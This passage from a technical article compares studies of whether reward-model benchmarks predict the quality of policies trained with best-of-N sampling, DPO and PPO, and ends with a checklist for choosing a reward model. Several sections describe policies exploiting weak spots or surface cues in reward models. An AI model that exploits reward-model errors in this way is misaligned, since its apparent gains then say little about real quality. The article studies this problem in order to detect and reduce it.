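Four of the nine trained policies rated no higher than the untrained one. The differences between those four and the untrained policy are within the margin of error, so training may have had no effect on them rather than made them worse. The best policy rated 38 points above the untrained one, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, and the policy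 trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model rated 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter model.

Frick and colleagues then compared these ratings with many benchmark scores. The best predictor was plain accuracy on individual human votes. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in PPE's voting data barely predicted the ratings. This makes sense, because a reward model in this experiment had to choose among 16 answers from one policy, and knowing which chatbots are better in general doesn't help with that.

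Accuracy on the automatically checked answers was a weaker predictor. The correlation between the two columns of the table is about 0.6. Of the five tests behind those answers, the maths test predicted the ratings best.

The human votes had an advantage, though, because they, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena and so reflect its visitors' tastes. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for answer style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on the checked answers predicted them as well as before.

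### The weakest category

A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score did. The voting data have six overlapping categories, such as hard prompts, coding and maths. Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores in each category to have the same mean and spread, so that a difficult category wouldn't always count as the weakest. They then summarised each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a value in between.

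For nearly every metric, the correlation rose as the summary moved towards the lowest score. For accuracy, it peaked at 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

The paper's overall correlation is 0.77, and with nine reward models the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means little. The best of many metrics will also look better than it is, because its rank is partly due to luck. But following the advice takes no extra work, since anyone who has the average also has the category scores.

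RewardBench was a worse predictor of usefulness. Among these nine reward models, those ranked higher on it tended to produce policies with lower ratings. Both Skywork models, one of which had reached first place on RewardBench, produced policies no better than the untrained one. All nine models had high RewardBench scores, so the experiment isn't evidence that a low score is a good sign, and it can't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from poor ones.

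### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. The policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering maths, code, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. The researchers graded the answers that each reward model scored highest, and the models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

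Factuality was the most predictive subset. The maths subset predicted results in maths and code especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the fact that none of the seven tests measures a similar skill.

A high correlation is unsurprising here, because most of the benchmark involves picking the best of four answers, which is much like picking the best of 16. The researchers also trained many of the 113 models themselves with different settings, so the models amount to fewer than 113 independent cases.

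The choice of policy also matters. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but so many of the 16 answers were right that even a poor reward model would often pick a good one, so they used a weaker policy whose answers varied more. A developer with a strong policy and easy prompts should therefore expect less benefit from a better reward model than the 0.87 suggests.

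### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

To test reward models in RLHF, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting Tulu policy separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They graded each resulting policy on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

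| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

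In the first row, benchmark scores vary by 19 points but PPO results by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, near the bottom of that group. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models in the second row, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels. Above a score of about 50, reward models with higher scores no longer produced better policies.

The last two rows contain reward models that didn't match the policy or its training. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, yet they barely improved the policy. Llama Instruct and Tulu start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so a reward model and a policy can be a poor match even when they share a pretrained model. The reward models in the last row had never trained on prompts like those used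 in PPO, but this mismatch reduced performance less.

Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They don't establish its cause, but in a separate test, reward models slightly favoured answers written by the model they were built from, which may partly explain it. They tested only five mismatched reward models, all with one policy, so the size of the loss could be quite different with other reward models or policies. The results also come from each policy's best checkpoint during training, so they wouldn't show a later collapse in performance.

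### Reconciling the two studies

The correlation depends heavily on which reward models are in the sample. The next table shows it, calculated from Malik and colleagues' results for the 17 models.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine good, matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

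Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores seem to predict PPO results well. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation reverses, because the mismatched models score high but produce weak policies. Among the nine good, matched models, scores and PPO results have little relationship. PPE's negative result for RewardBench also comes from a sample with no bad models, so it doesn't conflict with a positive correlation across a wider range of model quality.

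The algorithm also matters. In PPE's version of DPO, each reward model scored a fixed set of answers once, so the policy could not generate new answers that exploited the reward model's errors during training. This is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO. It may explain why ordinary accuracy predicted PPE's results fairly well, and why a mismatch between reward model and policy hurt those results less. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than the Llama policy, but it still produced the third-best result.

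The studies also measured different things. PPE's ratings record which answers people like, while most of Malik and colleagues' tests check whether answers are right. A reward model could easily lead to answers that people like more but that are no more accurate, or the reverse.

The results support using benchmark accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-N and to rule out bad ones for RLHF, but give little support for choosing the highest-scoring model for PPO.

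### Equal accuracy, different policies

Some of the gap between accuracy and RLHF results remains even when every reward model is built on the same language model as the policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the "golden" one, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes. This gave 90 combinations. For each, the researchers compared a policy $\pi$ optimised for the substitute with a policy $\pi^*$ optimised for the golden model:

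$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If training on the golden model raises the score by 2.0 and training on the substitute raises it by 1.5, the substitute delivers 75% of the possible gain.

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy could produce very different gains. Accuracy in one subject was also a poor predictor of PPO results in that subject. For maths, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

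Wen and colleagues also looked for test items that predict usefulness better. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, but taking the answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help. Answer quality mattered more. For best-of-N, the most informative items paired a middling answer with a worse one. For PPO, they paired a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

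In theory, accuracy could be enough. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then accuracy $a$ fixes how much true quality comes with each extra point of reward, on average:

$$\text{true gain per point of reward}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not the policy. At 75% accuracy, each point brings half a point of quality, and at 90% it brings about 0.9. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, some reward models strayed far from this relationship, probably because real errors, such as a preference for long answers, aren't independent noise.

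### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning depends on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training slows when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The result concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, which raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of those that score below it. If every answer scores close to the average, the policy gets only a weak training signal.

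Here is an invented example. A policy gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on the three pairs | – | 100% | 67% |
| Variance of the scores | – | 0.0003 | 0.127 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while Model B puts the poor answer above the fair one. In a simple policy that stores a separate number for each answer, true quality initially rises at the rate

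$$\sum_y p(y)^2\,\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability, $q$ its true quality and $r$ its reward, and the bars mark the policy's averages. For Model A, this is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.02+0\times0+(-0.5)\times(-0.02)}{9}\approx0.0022$$

and for Model B it is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5+0\times(-0.3)+(-0.5)\times(-0.2)}{9}\approx0.0389$$

The policy therefore improves about 17 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

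The size of this advantage depends on the algorithm. Some methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the example, that would remove B's advantage and make A about 25% faster. A developer could also multiply all of A's scores by 20. So low variance is a warning sign mainly when the training method uses raw scores, or when the score gaps are small on some prompts and large on others, which a single multiplier can't fix.

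The variance in scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly but give another policy's answers nearly identical scores. A fixed benchmark score can't measure this for a policy whose answers aren't in the benchmark.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues ask which of a reward model's errors actually harm training. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and sort the errors into three kinds:

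- **Harmful:** the reward model overrates a bad answer. If it scores the answer above the best one, the policy may learn to give the bad answer. A merely middling score can also delay training if the policy already gives that answer often.
- **Benign:** the error has almost no effect. This happens when the wrong score is still below the policy's average, so the answer generally doesn't become more likely, or when the policy almost never gives that answer.
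- **Beneficial:** the reward model underrates a mediocre answer that the policy gives more often than the best one. This stops the policy from settling for the mediocre answer.

The last kind is surprising, but it follows from how policy gradient works. In the simplified policy, the push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the pushes are

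$$\text{best: }0.01\times1.44=0.0144,\qquad \text{mediocre: }0.30\times1.24=0.372$$

With perfectly accurate rewards, the mediocre answer gets a push 26 times as strong as the best answer's. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, and then takes a very long time to find the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The mediocre answer then gets a slight push down, and the best answer gets a push up of about 0.02. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

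Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to obey two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start and each rule earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that obeyed both rules could teach it both. In some other cases, giving half points worked better.

### Harm-aware accuracy

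Shang and colleagues turn this analysis into a benchmark score. A developer first samples answers from the policy and calculates the reward model's average score for each prompt, $\bar V(x)$. An item then counts as correct if every rejected answer scores below the chosen answer or below that average:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,Y_r)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{y\in Y_r} r(x,y)<\max\big\{r(x,y_c),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

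Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2, the rejected one 1.5, and the policy's answers average 2.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both answers less likely. If the rejected answer scored 2.4, both measures would count an error.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a policy gradient method called RLOO, and repeated every run three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to approximate true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. Another version of the measure, which gave less weight to answers the language model would rarely generate, didn't consistently help.

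The gain was modest. The correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Scores on RewardBench 2's items predicted the results much worse than scores on items from the training prompts did, so developers benefit from testing on the prompts the policy will train on.

Harm-aware accuracy is also less useful when the policy is much better than the models that wrote the benchmark's answers. Most rejected answers will then score below the policy's average, so nearly every reward model will get a high score. The measure therefore needs test answers about as good as the policy's own.

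### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

With a generative reward model, a tester can also check the written reasons for its judgments. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved from an average of 53.9 to 59.1 on eight tests.

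The judges differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a wrong reason:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match a reference explanation. For example, a user might say that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is a cold lecture on anxiety. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points gets the item right. In RLHF, the same judge would also reward unsympathetic answers for their bullet points.

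Lai and colleagues combine the two measures into a fidelity score, the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reason are right. For RRM-32B on RewardBench 2, it is $0.885\times(1-0.367)\approx56\%$. Across the judges in the study, fidelity correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. The paper lists exact policy results for six other judges, all based on Qwen3. Among these six, accuracy correlates with the policies' average result at 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark, and fidelity at 0.81 to 0.92. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but with so few judges the difference could be due to chance.

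The reference reasons also come from a language model. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini 3 Pro was given the correct label and wrote an explanation for it. For HelpSteer3, it summarised comments by human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the reference reasons. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons when tested as a judge (1.7% on RewardBench 2), but this evidence is not very independent because the same model produced the reference reasons and did the matching. A judge that gave a valid reason missing from the reference reasons would be marked wrong. In a check of 53 HelpSteer3 items, Gemini's decisions agreed well with people's (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this tested only the matching, not the reference reasons.

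### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with reasons that people wrote. GPT-5 split each human explanation from HelpSteer3 into separate points and dropped vague remarks. Each judge had to list five reasons for its verdict, and another language model matched these with the human points, using each reason at most once. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points matched by the judge's reasons.

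One item asks for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second answer, and their four points included that the first leaves out the product's name and exceeds the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred the second answer, but o3 found three of the four points and o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised the second answer for its emojis and for stating that it was under 100 characters, without checking the length.

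Of the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. The choice of matching model made little difference, and the ranking of judges was similar on a separate set of creative-writing items with different annotators.

These 19 models show that accuracy and reasoning can come apart, but Wang and colleagues didn't use them to train policies. Their evidence on usefulness comes from two reward models built on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One earned rewards in training only for correct verdicts. The other also had to give reasons that matched the human points. Wang and colleagues then used each to train a policy, and graded the policies on Arena Hard v2:

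| Reward model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, while the 2-point gain on hard prompts isn't. Lai and colleagues found average gains of about 2 points when they trained judges in a similar way. Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse, with rationale consistency falling from 0.25 to 0.21. It rose to 0.37 when training rewarded the reasons too.

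Both studies suggest that checking a judge's written reasons helps identify judges that a policy can exploit. The method doesn't work for scalar models, which output a score without reasons. The written reasons may also not be what determined the verdict, so a judge could learn to give good explanations for choices it makes on other grounds.

### How to choose a reward model

1. **Decide how to measure success.** Pick human votes, automatic tests or expert grades that suit the product, and don't let any candidate reward model, or the model that labelled its training data, do the grading.
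2. **Make a shortlist from benchmark scores.** Use the subsets closest to the intended use, and drop candidates with a very weak category. Treat scores within the margin of error as equal, and keep several candidates.
3. **For best-of-N, run the real task.** Have the policy write N answers to a few hundred typical prompts, let each candidate pick its favourite, and grade the picks. Include a random pick as a baseline. This is cheap enough that nobody needs to rely on the benchmark alone.
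4. **For RLHF, match the reward model to the policy.** Prefer one built from the policy or a close relative, and trained on prompts like those the policy will see. If the best model on the leaderboard has a different origin, Malik and colleagues advise copying its training recipe instead of using the model itself.
5. **Test the candidates on the policy's own answers.** Check whether the scores for each prompt are spread out enough for the training algorithm, and label some pairs of these answers to measure accuracy. For a generative model, have people read the reasons behind at least 50 correct verdicts.
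6. **Run short training trials with two or three finalists.** Keep all other settings the same, and repeat each trial with another random seed if possible. Grade several checkpoints to catch over-optimisation.
7. **Compare the winner with the untrained policy.** If it isn't clearly better, try a different reward model or more suitable training data before paying for a full run.
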